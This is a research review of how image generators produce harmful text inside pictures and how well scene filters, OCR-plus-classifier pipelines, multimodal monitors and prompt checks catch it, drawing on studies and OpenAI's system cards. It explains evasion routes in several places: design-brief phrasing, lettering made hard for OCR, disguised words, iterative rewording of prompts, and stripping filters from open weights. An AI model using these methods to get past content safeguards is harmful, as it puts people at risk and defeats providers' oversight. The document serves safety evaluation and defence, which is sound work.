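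Training a model to generate images may also weaken its existing refusals. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model, gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of Peng and colleagues' malicious text requests. Bagel and Tar-7B, which other developers built from it to handle images as well, gave unsafe answers to 46.3% and 25.7%. In the same researchers' test of 630 harmful requests, Qwen put 94.2% of its probability on opening words that start a refusal, compared with 17.3% for Tar-7B and almost none for Bagel. But this weakening affects text answers too, so it can't by itself explain a gap between text and images. Commercial developers may also repeat their safety training after adding image generation.

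A second possibility is that the image model has little training in refusing requests, or no way to express a refusal. This explanation has the best support, at least for open models. Peng and colleagues blame the complete absence of picture refusals on designs that separate image generation from the part of the model that writes replies. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran Alibaba's open image editor on their own hardware, and it accepted all 5,940 requests. Alibaba's online version, based on the same model, blocked 6.8%, so the blocks probably came from safeguards Alibaba had put around the model.

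Commercial systems show a similar pattern. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5 usually refused harmful text requests in its own words, but when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 were asked for pictures, every refusal was a block by the surrounding system. OpenAI's report that its thinking mode produces fewer violating images would also fit, since that mode adds reasoning by a language model. However, a block could come from either a simple filter or a capable model with extensive safety training. GPT Image 2's score of 0% shows that a system can be very strict about blunt requests without the image model itself needing to refuse.

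The third possibility is that requests for pictures look like ordinary design work. Zhu and colleagues wrote 669 requests that read like instructions to a designer, specifying the content and layout of a harmful guide, document or poster. The 11 generators they tested refused 2.45% of them on average. GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38%, although it had apparently rejected every blunt request from Xie and colleagues.

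However, the AI system that drafted these requests had instructions to use placeholders for sensitive details and not to expand them into working procedures. A poster with a blank where the dangerous step should be is much less useful to a criminal, and it is less obvious that a model should refuse to draw it. The scoring rules also allowed a placeholder to count as fully realised harm if the request had asked for one. The low refusal rate is therefore good evidence that generators accept harmful-looking design briefs, but weak evidence that they would supply the missing details.

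Research on image editing provides some independent evidence that wording affects refusals. Yang and colleagues gave editing systems from Google and OpenAI safe and unsafe pictures with various instructions. Google's system refused 87.1% of openly harmful instructions and OpenAI's refused 81.6%, with almost no difference between safe and unsafe pictures. When an unsafe picture came with a neutral instruction, the refusal rates fell to 24.2% and 22.4%. OpenAI's system also refused one harmful instruction every time but allowed another a third of the time, even though a moderation tool had given both the same score. If checks depend this heavily on wording, a design brief could produce harmful text that a model would refuse to give in response to a blunt question.

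But chatbots may have the same weakness. A request for a poster's text would sound just as much like design work as a request for the poster itself. Rewording Zhu and colleagues' 669 requests to ask for typed text and sending them to chat models would show whether asking for a picture makes any difference.

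## Do image filters read the words?

Some image filters read the words, but many common ones don't. Filters that classify what a picture shows miss most harmful writing. Filters that extract the text first catch most of it when the layout is ordinary, but can miss most of it when someone has made the text hard for software to read. Large multimodal models read text in images best, but they cost more to run, and there is little evidence on how well they filter harmful writing.

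### Filters that classify the scene

Many image filters use CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. CLIP converts a picture or text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. OpenAI trained it to give pictures and their captions similar vectors, so the vector for a photo of a dog is close to the vector for the words "a photo of a dog".

Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out how the filter in an open image generator uses these vectors:

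1. CLIP converts the finished picture into a vector.
2. The filter compares this vector with 17 stored vectors, each of which represents a forbidden concept.
3. If the similarity to any concept is above that concept's threshold, the user gets a black image.

The comparison uses a measure called cosine similarity. For a picture vector p and a concept vector c, it is

similarity = (p · c) / (|p| × |c|)

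The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. Dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

To use invented numbers, the picture of the kettle whiteboard might have a similarity of 0.30 to "a whiteboard in a kitchen" and 0.08 to "nudity". If the threshold for nudity is 0.20, the picture passes. It would also pass if the steps explained how to make a poison, because the numbers would barely change.

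The developers had published the 17 vectors but not the concepts behind them. Rando and colleagues tried likely words until their vectors matched the published ones, and found that all 17 concepts were sexual. The filter didn't cover violence or written instructions.

Adding a concept for dangerous instructions probably wouldn't help much. CLIP was trained on captions, which usually describe the most noticeable things in a picture, so it learned to recognise a whiteboard, not to understand a paragraph on it. It also represents the whole picture with one vector, and a few lines of text are a small part of the picture. The standard version of CLIP shrinks each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves a page of writing too blurred to read.

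In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence that the scene affects a picture's CLIP vector more than the message does. They made 1,571 pictures of ordinary scenery that contained disguised hateful messages. Pictures of the same scenery had similar vectors, whatever the message was. But the messages were deliberately hard to see, and clearly visible writing would probably affect the vectors more.

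CLIP can recognize some writing in pictures, perhaps because web captions often repeat the words in a picture. When Liu and colleagues examined 1,000 captioned pictures from LAION, a large web collection, about a quarter contained text that matched the caption. Kumar and colleagues ran the Stable Diffusion filter on pictures containing a single offensive word, and it flagged 27% to 46% of them, depending on the generator. Many of the words were sexual, which probably helped, given the concepts the filter checks for. A different scene filter flagged only 6% to 16%.

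Scene filters do much worse on longer text. Xie and colleagues tested two of them on pictures of harmful text that their attack software had got GPT Image 2 to produce. A CLIP filter missed 95% of the harmful pictures and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless ones. Q16, which other researchers built on CLIP using examples of morally good and bad images, missed 78% and wrongly blocked 7%. Q16 was about three times as likely to flag a harmful picture as a harmless one, which is better than guessing but far too weak to rely on.

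### Commercial moderation services

Companies that run websites and apps often send pictures to a moderation service instead of building their own filter. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, compared OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon's Rekognition and Google's ShieldGemma on 1,500 pictures from five open generators. Eight people labelled the pictures, and each picture received at least four votes. The table shows recall, the share of harmful pictures that each service caught.

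| Service | Violence | Hate speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 68.6% | 4.3% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 63.4% | 6.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 37.2% | 56.0% |

Two of the three services caught most of the violence but almost none of the hate speech. This only partly tests whether the filters read words, because many of the hateful pictures relied on symbols or scenes instead. Some did contain writing, and Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that misspelt or distorted words may have hidden part of the meaning from the filters.

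ShieldGemma's 56% is less impressive than it looks, since only 22.4% of the pictures it flagged were hateful. The others may have been harmful in other ways. ShieldGemma has no category for hate speech, so the researchers counted a flag for any reason. A gory picture correctly flagged as violent would count as a mistake in the hate speech test.

OpenAI scored low because its current guide for developers lists hate, harassment and instructions for illicit acts as "Text only" categories. If a developer sends an image without accompanying text, it always scores 0 in these categories. A photo of a whiteboard with instructions for a burglary would therefore score 0 for illicit instructions, however legible the writing was. The category for self-harm instructions, however, covers images too.

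OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* says that the service is based on GPT-4o, which can read text in images, so the limit is probably not the model's ability to read. A developer who wants to check the writing in an image still has to extract it and send it to the service as text.

Stricter settings wouldn't always fix this either. Giakoumoglou and colleagues measured how often each service gave a harmful picture a higher score than a harmless one, where 50% is no better than chance. For hate speech, OpenAI's service did so 49% of the time, so no threshold would separate the two groups. For self-harm it did so 95% of the time, but it caught only 14.9% of the harmful pictures because its default threshold is very high. A developer could lower that threshold and catch far more of them, but would also get more false alarms.

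### Extracting the text first

A filter can avoid these problems by first extracting the text from the picture. OCR software finds the areas that contain writing, recognises the letters, and joins them into lines in an estimated reading order. A text classifier then scores the transcript, and the filter blocks the picture if the score is too high.

Both stages have to work, so the chance of catching a harmful picture is

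P(caught) = P(read) × P(flagged given read)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software reads 90% of harmful pictures correctly and the classifier flags 80% of the harmful texts it receives. The filter then catches 72% of harmful pictures (0.9 × 0.8). If an unusual layout cuts the share the software can read to 30%, the filter catches 24% (0.3 × 0.8), and even a perfect classifier would raise that only to 30%.

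The formula simplifies by treating a text as either read or not read. A classifier can often recognise a page of instructions even if the software misreads several words, but one misread letter can hide a slur.

Kumar and colleagues' test of offensive words nearly isolates the effect of reading text from an image. Their filter combined OCR with Detoxify, a classifier that had flagged every one of the words when they were typed, so nearly all the misses must have come from the picture or from how OCR read it. The generators are in order of how many offensive pictures the filter caught.

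| Generator | Caught by OCR and Detoxify |
| --- | --- |
| Flux | 91% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 76% |
| Infinity | 65% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 61% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 50% |

Flux had the clearest lettering, and its pictures were the easiest to check. Better text rendering therefore also makes ordinary writing easier for filters to read. Stable Diffusion XL spells badly, so some of the pictures the filter missed may have been too garbled to offend anyone, although Kumar and colleagues show examples that people could still recognise.

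Xie and colleagues tested this approach on longer texts. They used EasyOCR, a free OCR program, and Llama Guard, an open model from Meta that classifies harmful text. Together these missed only 9% of harmful pictures with an ordinary layout, compared with 95% and 78% for the scene filters. But when the researchers made the text harder for software to read while keeping it readable for people, the filter missed up to 81%, presumably because Llama Guard was no longer receiving the text intact.

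A provider could use a better tool than EasyOCR, which dates from 2020, so 81% isn't a fixed limit on what OCR can do. The result still shows that a test on ordinary layouts can make a filter look much safer than it would be against someone trying to get past it.

Even if a filter read the words in an image perfectly, it could still misclassify them. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* reports how well the company's moderation model classifies typed text, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.950 for sexual text, 0.790 for hate and 0.747 for advice on illicit acts. The lower scores may be partly due to those categories being rare in the test data. But instructions are probably also harder to classify than sexual text, because they consist mostly of ordinary words, and a line like "Heat gently, then filter" could come from a cookery book.

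### Models that read and look at the same time

A multimodal model such as GPT-4o can read the writing in an image and interpret it together with the picture. It doesn't need a separate OCR program, and a provider can describe in plain language what the model should block.

Qu and colleagues compared such models with ordinary filters. They made 23 pictures, each plainly showing one slur or hateful phrase, then disguised the same words in 604 pictures of ordinary scenery. The table shows the share of pictures each filter flagged.

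| Filter | Plainly shown | Disguised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google SafeSearch | 0% | 1% |
| Microsoft image moderation | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI moderation | 4% | 1% |
| Microsoft multimodal moderation | 22% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 65% | 3% |
| Q16 | 70% | 21% |
| GPT-4V | 83% | 1% |
| Gemini 2 | 87% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 2% |

Among multimodal models, GPT-4o flagged every plain picture, while LLaVA-Next, an open model, flagged only 9%. The four commercial moderation services missed at least three-quarters of these pictures. The Stable Diffusion filter and Q16 did surprisingly well, probably because a single word filled each picture.

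The multimodal models missed almost all of the disguised words. Blurring the pictures and increasing their contrast before the check raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70%. Qu and colleagues also trained a classifier that reached 94% accuracy on similar pictures, although some of the same messages may have appeared in both the training and test sets.

All the pictures of words in the table were hateful, so the table doesn't show how often each filter would block harmless writing. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are probably better at reading text in images.

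An image filter that can read may still miss harmful text if it was trained to judge scenes. LlavaGuard is a multimodal model trained to judge whether pictures are safe. When Ying and colleagues added it as a filter, their attack's success rate on Nano Banana Pro fell only from 68% to 65%. They blame its training, which taught it to recognise objectionable scenes. Harmful text can appear in an unobjectionable scene, such as on a whiteboard in a classroom.

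The best independent evidence from 2026 that general-purpose models could do this job is indirect and comes from studies that used them as judges. GPT-4o's verdicts in Ying and colleagues' study and GPT-5's in Xie and colleagues' study mostly matched people's verdicts.

But judging is easier than filtering, because GPT-4o as a judge had the original harmful request to compare with the picture. A filter has only the picture and perhaps the user's prompt, which an attacker may have written to sound innocent. The agreement between judges and people is therefore closer to an upper limit on how well the same models would do as filters. OpenAI checks its generated pictures with a safety reasoning model and has published figures for that model's recall.

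The main drawback of large models is the computing power they need. OpenAI's generators produce 4 billion pictures a week, or about 6,600 every second. If each check took two seconds, about 13,000 checks would be running at any moment. A provider could reduce the load by using lightweight software to find the pictures that contain writing and sending only those to the large model. But if that software missed the writing in a picture, the large model would never check it.

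### When the picture and the words are each harmless

A photo of a frozen lake with thin, cracked ice is harmless on its own, and a sign that says "Safe for skating" is harmless in most places. But a picture of that sign beside that lake could get someone killed.

A scene filter would detect a lake in winter, and an OCR filter would extract three words that are harmless on their own. Running both filters doesn't help, because neither would flag anything. Only a check that considers the sign and the ice together could detect the danger.

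The same problem occurs with offensive text. Kumar and colleagues give the example of "yellow fever", which names a disease in a picture of a hospital but can be a crude remark about ethnicity and sex beside certain people. None of the text classifiers they tried flagged it.

For their 2024 study of such combinations, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 1,400 requests covering hate speech, physical harm, fraud and pornography. They discarded any request whose scene or wording was harmful by itself. Across the nine generators, the share of harmful pictures ranged from 7% to 69%.

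The filters of the time were little better than no filter. In the hate speech category, about 60% of the pictures were harmless, so a filter that blocked nothing would have been right 60% of the time. Q16 was right 65% of the time, and two other image filters scored slightly below 60%. Q16's advantage was even smaller for fraud and pornography.

Checks on the requests did no better. One in five requests in that test was harmful, so a check that blocked nothing would score 80%. OpenAI's moderation service scored 80.3% on hate speech. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, scored at most 71.0% overall, even with detailed instructions and worked examples. It may have caught some harmful requests that the others missed, but it must have blocked many harmless ones too. A filter that Liu and colleagues trained specially for these combinations scored 80.0%.

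These are old models, and newer ones reason much better about pictures. But the problem persists in practice. When Xu and colleagues reused requests from this study in 2026, GPT Image 2 still produced a picture for most of them. GPT-4o's modest agreement with human labels in the 2024 study suggests that deciding which combinations are harmful is also inherently difficult.

### Checking the request instead

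A provider can also try to stop harmful text by checking the prompt before the generator draws anything. This saves the computation needed to make the picture, and the appearance of the lettering can't affect the check. However, if the generator composes the text itself, the wording isn't in the prompt and can only be predicted.

Simple prompt checks do little to stop determined attackers. Xie and colleagues tested a keyword filter, which looks for forbidden words, and a perplexity filter, which looks for text so unusual that a language model predicts it poorly. The filters missed 95% and 96% of the attacks, respectively, because the prompts were fluent and avoided obvious words. Llama Guard 2, which classifies text by meaning, lowered the success rate of Ying and colleagues' attack on the open model Qwen-Image only from 71% to 69%.

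Checking for intent works much better. Ying and colleagues instructed Gemini 3 Flash, a fast language model from Google, to work out what text a request was meant to produce, even if the request didn't state it. They tested it on 400 prompts.

| Type of prompt | Blocked, out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Attacks that seek harmful text | 64 |
| Attacks that seek harmful scenes | 78 |
| Descriptions of everyday pictures | 3 |
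| Exam questions | 1 |

The check took less than two seconds per prompt. It caught nearly two-thirds of the attacks meant to produce harmful text and wrongly blocked 4 of the 200 harmless prompts, or 2%. With so few harmless prompts, the true rate of wrongful blocks could easily be between about 1% and 5%.

The 64% could be too high or too low as a guide to real use. The researchers designed the check with this kind of attack in mind, which helped it, and an attacker who knew about the check could keep rewording a request until it passed. But the test prompts came from software built to get past filters, and most people who ask for something harmful are probably less careful.

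Prompt checks and image checks work best together because they fail for different reasons. If the intent check misses 36% of attacks and an OCR filter misses 9% of ordinary layouts, the two together would miss about 3% (0.36 × 0.09), assuming their failures are unrelated. But someone careful enough to disguise the request may also disguise the lettering, and the OCR filter's miss rate could then be closer to 81% than to 9%.

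### Training a generator not to write certain words

Anyone who downloads a generator can switch off the filters around it, so researchers have tried to change the generators themselves.

Kumar and colleagues retrained the text encoders of Stable Diffusion 3. They paired each offensive word with a similar but harmless one, such as "scumbag" with "stuff bag". They then adjusted the encoders until the vector for a prompt with the offensive word nearly matched the original encoders' vector for the harmless version. If this works, a request for a sign with an insult on it produces a sign with harmless text. They trained on 337 words and tested on 100 others to see whether the effect would carry over to new words.

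They compared the result with two earlier methods. AURA weakens the parts of a network that are most active when it produces toxic text, and Safe-CLIP retrains the encoder to move unsafe requests towards safe ones. OCR software read the pictures before and after each change, and scores out of 100 measured how well the letters matched the requested word. A good method would greatly lower the score for offensive words without changing the score for harmless ones.

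| Method | Harmless words | Offensive words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kumar and colleagues | 90 → 60 | 93 → 69 |
| AURA | 90 → 58 | 93 → 56 |
| Safe-CLIP | 90 → 66 | 93 → 60 |

By this measure, the new method damaged harmless words more than offensive ones, and both older methods did slightly better. Kumar and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from another measure, which counts the wrong letters in the closest match to the requested word anywhere in the picture. With the new method, offensive words gained about two wrong letters on average and harmless words less than one. So it is unclear whether the method targets offensive words. All three methods clearly made the generator worse at writing in general.

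More recent work has mostly returned to harmful imagery rather than harmful text within images. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) also retrains the text encoder, but measures success by how often the generator draws unsafe scenes. One of its picture-quality tests uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, which can barely produce legible text. *PromptSafe* (2025) keeps the user's prompt unchanged and puts a learned signal in front of it to steer the generator away from harmful imagery. For training, a language model rewrote unsafe requests as safe ones, so the method needs no collection of unsafe pictures.

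This kind of retraining would probably do little about dangerous instructions. A developer can try to replace a slur because it is a single word, but instructions for making a poison may use only words that also appear in a chemistry lesson or on a bottle of cleaning fluid. Kumar and colleagues' method also depends on a particular kind of text encoder, and they say it doesn't directly apply to newer designs that generate pictures differently.

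### The cost of blocking too much

A filter that only looks for dangerous words would block plenty of harmless pictures. A safety poster may warn people never to mix bleach with ammonia because the fumes can kill. A bank may show customers what a fraudulent message looks like, a history teacher may want a wartime propaganda leaflet for a lesson, and a news site may need an illustration of a hateful banner at a march.

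OpenAI warns developers that its moderation service can flag even a refusal if it discusses the harmful content, so they should treat the scores as signals and not as automatic decisions to block. A poster that says what not to do can be flagged for the same reason.

Scene filters make stranger mistakes. Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photo of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts. When they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. CLIP placed pictures of Trump close to one of the forbidden concepts. Nobody had designed the filter to treat Trump differently, and users could not have known why it did.

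The published false positive rates probably understate how often filters flag harmless writing. The harmless prompts in Ying and colleagues' test were exam questions and descriptions of everyday pictures, not requests for warning posters or lessons about crime. Zhu and colleagues' set of 200 harmless pictures in the same formats as the harmful ones is closer to a realistic test. An even harder set would pair each harmful text with a harmless one on the same subject, such as a recipe for a poison and a leaflet on treating people who have swallowed it.

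In the earlier one-in-a-million example, a check with the intent check's error rates would stop about 2,600 of the 4,000 harmful pictures each week. It would also block about 80 million harmless pictures, or roughly 31,000 for each harmful one it stopped.

A provider could have a slower, more capable model re-examine everything the first check flags. This would clear most of the harmless pictures, and the slower model would have to review only about 2% of requests. It would not help with the roughly 1,400 harmful requests that the first check missed. To catch those, the provider would have to make the first check flag more requests, which would also send many more safety posters and history lessons to the second model.

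## What do the providers check, and how well does it work?

OpenAI checks the request, everything that goes into the image generator, and the finished picture. In the company's own tests, which use requests designed to break its rules, roughly 1% of attempts get a prohibited picture through to the user. That figure covers all kinds of harm, so it is a poor guide to how often harmful writing gets through. Comparable figures from other large providers are hard to find.

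### OpenAI's three checks

OpenAI says that safety classifiers in Images 2.0 check the request, and that a monitor then checks both what goes into the image tool and the finished picture. Any of these checks can stop the user from getting a picture.

The monitor is a multimodal model that OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies, so it should be much better than a scene filter at noticing harmful writing. But OpenAI doesn't explain how the monitor reads a page of text. It could miss small print if it receives a shrunken copy of the picture, and the card doesn't give the resolution it works at.

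By September 2026, when it released Images 2.5, OpenAI had replaced the classifiers in the first check with a language model. It had also started to analyse uploaded pictures together with their prompts, to catch malicious edits. An instruction to make a document look more official is harmless for a school newsletter but not for a forged court summons, so checking the instruction alone isn't enough to distinguish them. Yang and colleagues had found this weakness in image editors from OpenAI and Google.

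OpenAI also marks its pictures so that people can find out where they came from. It attaches C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of a file's origin, and since September it has added SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. The watermark is a backup, because metadata disappears if someone takes a screenshot. These marks could help a bank show that a letter in its name is a fake, but they don't make dangerous instructions any safer, since the instructions work whether or not the reader knows that an AI system drew them.

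### The April test of instant mode

OpenAI published enough detail about Images 2.0 to show what each check contributes. It started with 3,112 prompts designed to produce pictures that break its rules, on subjects such as violence and sex, and generated a picture from each in instant mode, the ordinary mode without extra reasoning. An AI grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide whether the picture broke the rules.

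The grader found violations in 685 of the pictures (22.0%). OpenAI calculated that its image check would have caught 598 of these (87.3%) and its prompt check 529 (77.2%). At least one of the two checks would have caught 658 (96.1%), so 27 would have reached the user.

The table divides the violations by the check that caught them. OpenAI gives the totals and the number that only the prompt check caught, and the first two rows are calculated from those figures by subtraction.

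| Caught by | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both checks | 469 | 173 |
| Image check only | 129 | 184 |
| Prompt check only | 60 | 49 |
| Neither | 27 | 58 |
| All violations | 685 | 464 |
| All pictures | 3,112 | 6,944 |

The prompt check was weaker, but in instant mode it caught 60 of the 87 violations that the image check missed.

The two checks failed almost independently in this test. In instant mode, the image check missed 12.7% of the violations and the prompt check missed 22.8%. If these failures were unrelated, both checks would have missed about 2.9% of the violations (0.127 × 0.228), or 20 pictures. Both actually missed 27, slightly more than chance would predict. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives 56 pictures, and both checks missed 58.

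### Why thinking mode ends up with a similar rate

In thinking mode, the combined recall of the two checks was only 87.5%. They missed 12.5% of the violations, compared with 3.9% in instant mode. Yet almost the same share of all the pictures would have reached users as violations, because thinking mode produced so many fewer to begin with:

share shown = share that break the rules × share of those that the checks miss

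- Instant mode: 22.0% × 3.9% = 0.87%
- Thinking mode: 6.7% × 12.5% = 0.84%

OpenAI attributes the smaller number of violations to training the thinking model to turn a harmful request into a safe one instead of simply drawing what the user asked for. For instance, if a user asks for a poster about making a poison, such a model might draw one about what to do if someone swallows it. If thinking mode had produced as many violations as instant mode, with the same recall, about 2.8% of its pictures would have been violations that reached the user.

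OpenAI doesn't explain why recall fell. One likely reason is that the thinking model avoids the obvious violations, so those that remain are subtler and harder for any check to catch. The prompt check's recall dropped from 77.2% to 47.8%, which fits this explanation because it suggests that the prompts behind the remaining violations looked more innocent.

Grader mistakes could also make recall look worse than it is. If the grader wrongly marked 0.5% of harmless pictures as violations, that would add about 12 false violations in instant mode and 32 in thinking mode, where harmless pictures are far more common. The checks would rightly let most of these pictures through, but the test would count those as misses. Judging each picture ten times reduces random errors, but not errors the grader makes every time.

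The 6,944 pictures in the thinking-mode results also come from only 3,112 prompts. The first run produced so few violations that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to get more pictures, so some of the 58 missed pictures may be repeated failures on the same prompts.

Without the checks, 22.0% of instant mode's pictures in this test would have been violations that reached the user, compared with 6.7% of thinking mode's. But thinking mode can research its subject, so a harmful infographic that gets through might be more accurate. The test counts violations but doesn't measure how useful they would be.

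### The September figures

When OpenAI released Images 2.5, it compared the model's two versions, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0. The table shows the results for the prompts, which OpenAI again designed to produce violations.

| Model | Safe picture | Unsafe picture blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
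| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |

Both new versions showed fewer unsafe pictures than Images 2.0, but the differences were not statistically significant, overall or in any single category, so they could be due to chance. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which compares two models on the same prompts and considers only the prompts where their results differ. The increase in safe pictures was significant for both versions, so the generators themselves probably became a little safer.

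The rate for Images 2.0 is nearly twice the 0.87% that OpenAI reported for instant mode in April. The company doesn't explain the change. The generator produced a similar share of unsafe pictures in both tests, 22.0% in April and about 24.7% in September. Most of the increase came from the checks, which missed 3.9% of the unsafe pictures in April and about 6.6% in September. OpenAI may have used harder prompts or stricter grading the second time. These rates depend heavily on the test, so a difference of half a percentage point between two system cards doesn't show that one model is safer.

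OpenAI has since released Images 2.6, so the September figures describe the previous version. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index page lists a system card for Images 2.6 that covers safety evaluations and safeguards.

### The weakest category

Written instructions for crimes would probably fall under OpenAI's "Nonviolent & Violent Wrongdoing" category, where both versions of Images 2.5 had their highest rate of unsafe pictures. The first three columns of figures in this table show the share of prompts that led to an unsafe picture reaching the user. The last column, calculated from OpenAI's figures, shows roughly what share of Sunburst's unsafe pictures the checks stopped.

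| Category | Images 2.0 | Sunburst | Flare | Stopped (Sunburst) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 99% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 1.93% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 96% |
| Extremism | 2.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 1.51% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Political | 1.06% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 96% |
| Abuse | 2.54% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 94% |
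| Wrongdoing | 2.45% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 78% |
| Other | 2.08% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 94% |

The results for wrongdoing, in the last column, are the most worrying. The checks stopped only 78% of Sunburst's unsafe pictures in that category and about 74% of Flare's, compared with 99% of Sunburst's unsafe sexual pictures. However, only about 13% of the wrongdoing prompts led Sunburst to produce an unsafe picture, compared with about 90% of the sexual prompts.

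This pattern makes sense because nudity is usually obvious, but whether a diagram helps someone commit a crime depends on what it means. OpenAI's moderation model for developers has a similar weakness with typed text.

The numbers of unsafe pictures are small, however. The published percentages are consistent with 245 prompts about wrongdoing, with 7 unsafe pictures shown for Sunburst, 8 for Flare and 6 for Images 2.0. If those are the real counts, Sunburst's true rate on prompts like these could easily be anywhere from about 1.4% to 5.8%. There is fairly strong evidence that wrongdoing is harder to catch than sexual content, but very weak evidence that Images 2.5 is worse at catching it than Images 2.0.

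OpenAI doesn't define the category in the card, so some of these pictures may have shown a crime without explaining how to commit one. Other harmful writing probably falls under other categories, with slurs under hate, threats under abuse and instructions for self-harm under self-harm.

### What the totals don't reveal

Neither the April card nor the September card has a table that separates written harm from drawn harm, so overall recall could be high even if the checks did poorly on writing. Suppose 5% of the 685 violations in the April test, or 34 pictures, were harmful only because of their text. If all 27 pictures that both checks missed were in this group, the checks would have caught only 7 of the 34, or 21%, and overall recall would still be 96.1%.

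There is no reason to think the real number is that low. OpenAI's monitor is a capable multimodal model with a special policy for biological risks in images. OpenAI tested that policy on 772 images and found that the monitor did about as well as the company's filters for typed text. OpenAI didn't publish the recall, and the result covers only biological risks.

The cards also don't report how often the checks block harmless pictures. All the prompts in the main tests were attempts to produce something harmful, so a system that blocked every request would have got a perfect score. For its first native image generator, OpenAI (2025) turned conversations with its red-teamers (people hired to look for weaknesses) into an automated test that also tracked refusals of harmless requests. Repeating that measurement on current systems would help to show whether the checks that achieve high recall also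 block harmless posters made by teachers and safety officers.

### What is known about other providers

No equivalent of OpenAI's April table seems to be available for the image models of Google, ByteDance, Alibaba, xAI or Black Forest Labs, the developer of Flux. These companies may still check the words, and a provider may have good reason to keep its filters private, since a detailed description could help attackers. But without one, outsiders have to infer what the filters do from what gets through.

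Google's systems check for some harmful writing, since Nano Banana 2 drew only about a fifth of the hateful signs that Xu and colleagues requested. That result doesn't show whether Google checks the finished images or only the prompts, because the hateful text was in both.

ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro drew nearly all of the same statements, so any check on the text in the signs must have let them through. A cheaper version, Seedream 5.0 Lite, produced harmful text for only about a third of Xie and colleagues' plain requests, so ByteDance's safeguards may be stricter about dangerous instructions than about hate speech. Differences between the two models or the two tests could also explain the gap.

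None of these results shows which safeguard acted, so they are a poor guide to how each provider would handle text that its own system wrote.

### Open models without the checks

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a network learns during training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download the model and run it. The provider's checks are separate programs that usually run on the provider's servers, so they don't come with the weights. If a download does include a filter, the user can switch it off.

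The online version of Alibaba's image editor blocked 6.8% of Yang and colleagues' requests, and the downloaded version blocked none. The difference is fairly small because the online version was permissive too, and it would be larger for a stricter provider.

Someone who runs a model at home also avoids the checks that happen later. OpenAI reviews conversations for signs of biological misuse and can suspend accounts, but a downloaded model can be used without an account. The user can also skip any step that adds a watermark.

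The only remaining safeguards are those the developer built into the model itself. Developers commonly remove harmful pictures from the training data, as OpenAI also does for its own models. This can make a generator bad at drawing nudity, because it has seen few examples. It does much less to stop a generator from copying a harmful sentence, since harmful sentences use the same letters and words as harmless ones. Filtering could still limit the harmful text a model composes itself, by keeping information about dangerous subjects out of its training data.

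Poor lettering used to provide some accidental protection, but it is disappearing as open models catch up with commercial ones.

Many people use open models through websites, which may add their own filters. Two sites could therefore offer the same model with very different safeguards, and testing one site would reveal little about the other.

### Why OpenAI and outside researchers get such different numbers

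OpenAI reports that only about 1% of hostile prompts to Images 2.0 get an unsafe picture through to the user. Xie and colleagues report that over 90% of their attacks on GPT Image 2, the same generation of model, succeeded. Both can be true, mainly because OpenAI used a fixed list of prompts, while the researchers' software kept changing its prompts to find ones that worked.

The best evidence for this is that none of Xie and colleagues' plain requests succeeded on GPT Image 2 before the software refined them. The model and the definition of success stayed the same, so neither can explain the later rise in the success rate. On a fixed list of blunt requests, the outside researchers had a lower success rate than OpenAI did.

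The two rates also measure different things. OpenAI reports the share of attempts that produce an unsafe result, while an attack study usually reports the share of harmful goals that the attacker eventually achieves, which takes only one success in several attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.87% chance of succeeding, an attacker would need about 80 attempts for a 50% chance of getting one harmful picture. With three attempts, the most that Ying and colleagues allowed, the chance would be only 2.6%.

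Repetition alone therefore can't explain the high attack rates. The attackers' software also makes each new attempt more likely to succeed than the last, because it can drop what failed and build on what nearly worked. The chance of success also varies a lot between requests. When Xu and colleagues resubmitted requests that GPT Image 2 had turned down, about 16% produced a picture, far more than 0.87%.

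People can do something similar by hand. CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts* describes an investigation, reported by the BBC, in which researchers made small changes to a light-hearted prompt until ChatGPT produced graphic violence and sexualised pictures. The altered prompts didn't explicitly ask for either. The harm was in what the pictures showed rather than in written text, but the case shows why a list of prompts written in advance can miss a weakness that a patient tester finds.

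OpenAI acknowledges part of this limitation in the September card, where it says that its findings apply to a fixed set of adversarial prompts and to the particular models and safeguards it tested. A fixed set is still useful because it allows a fair comparison between one model and the next, but it can become too easy if developers use the failures it reveals to improve their checks.

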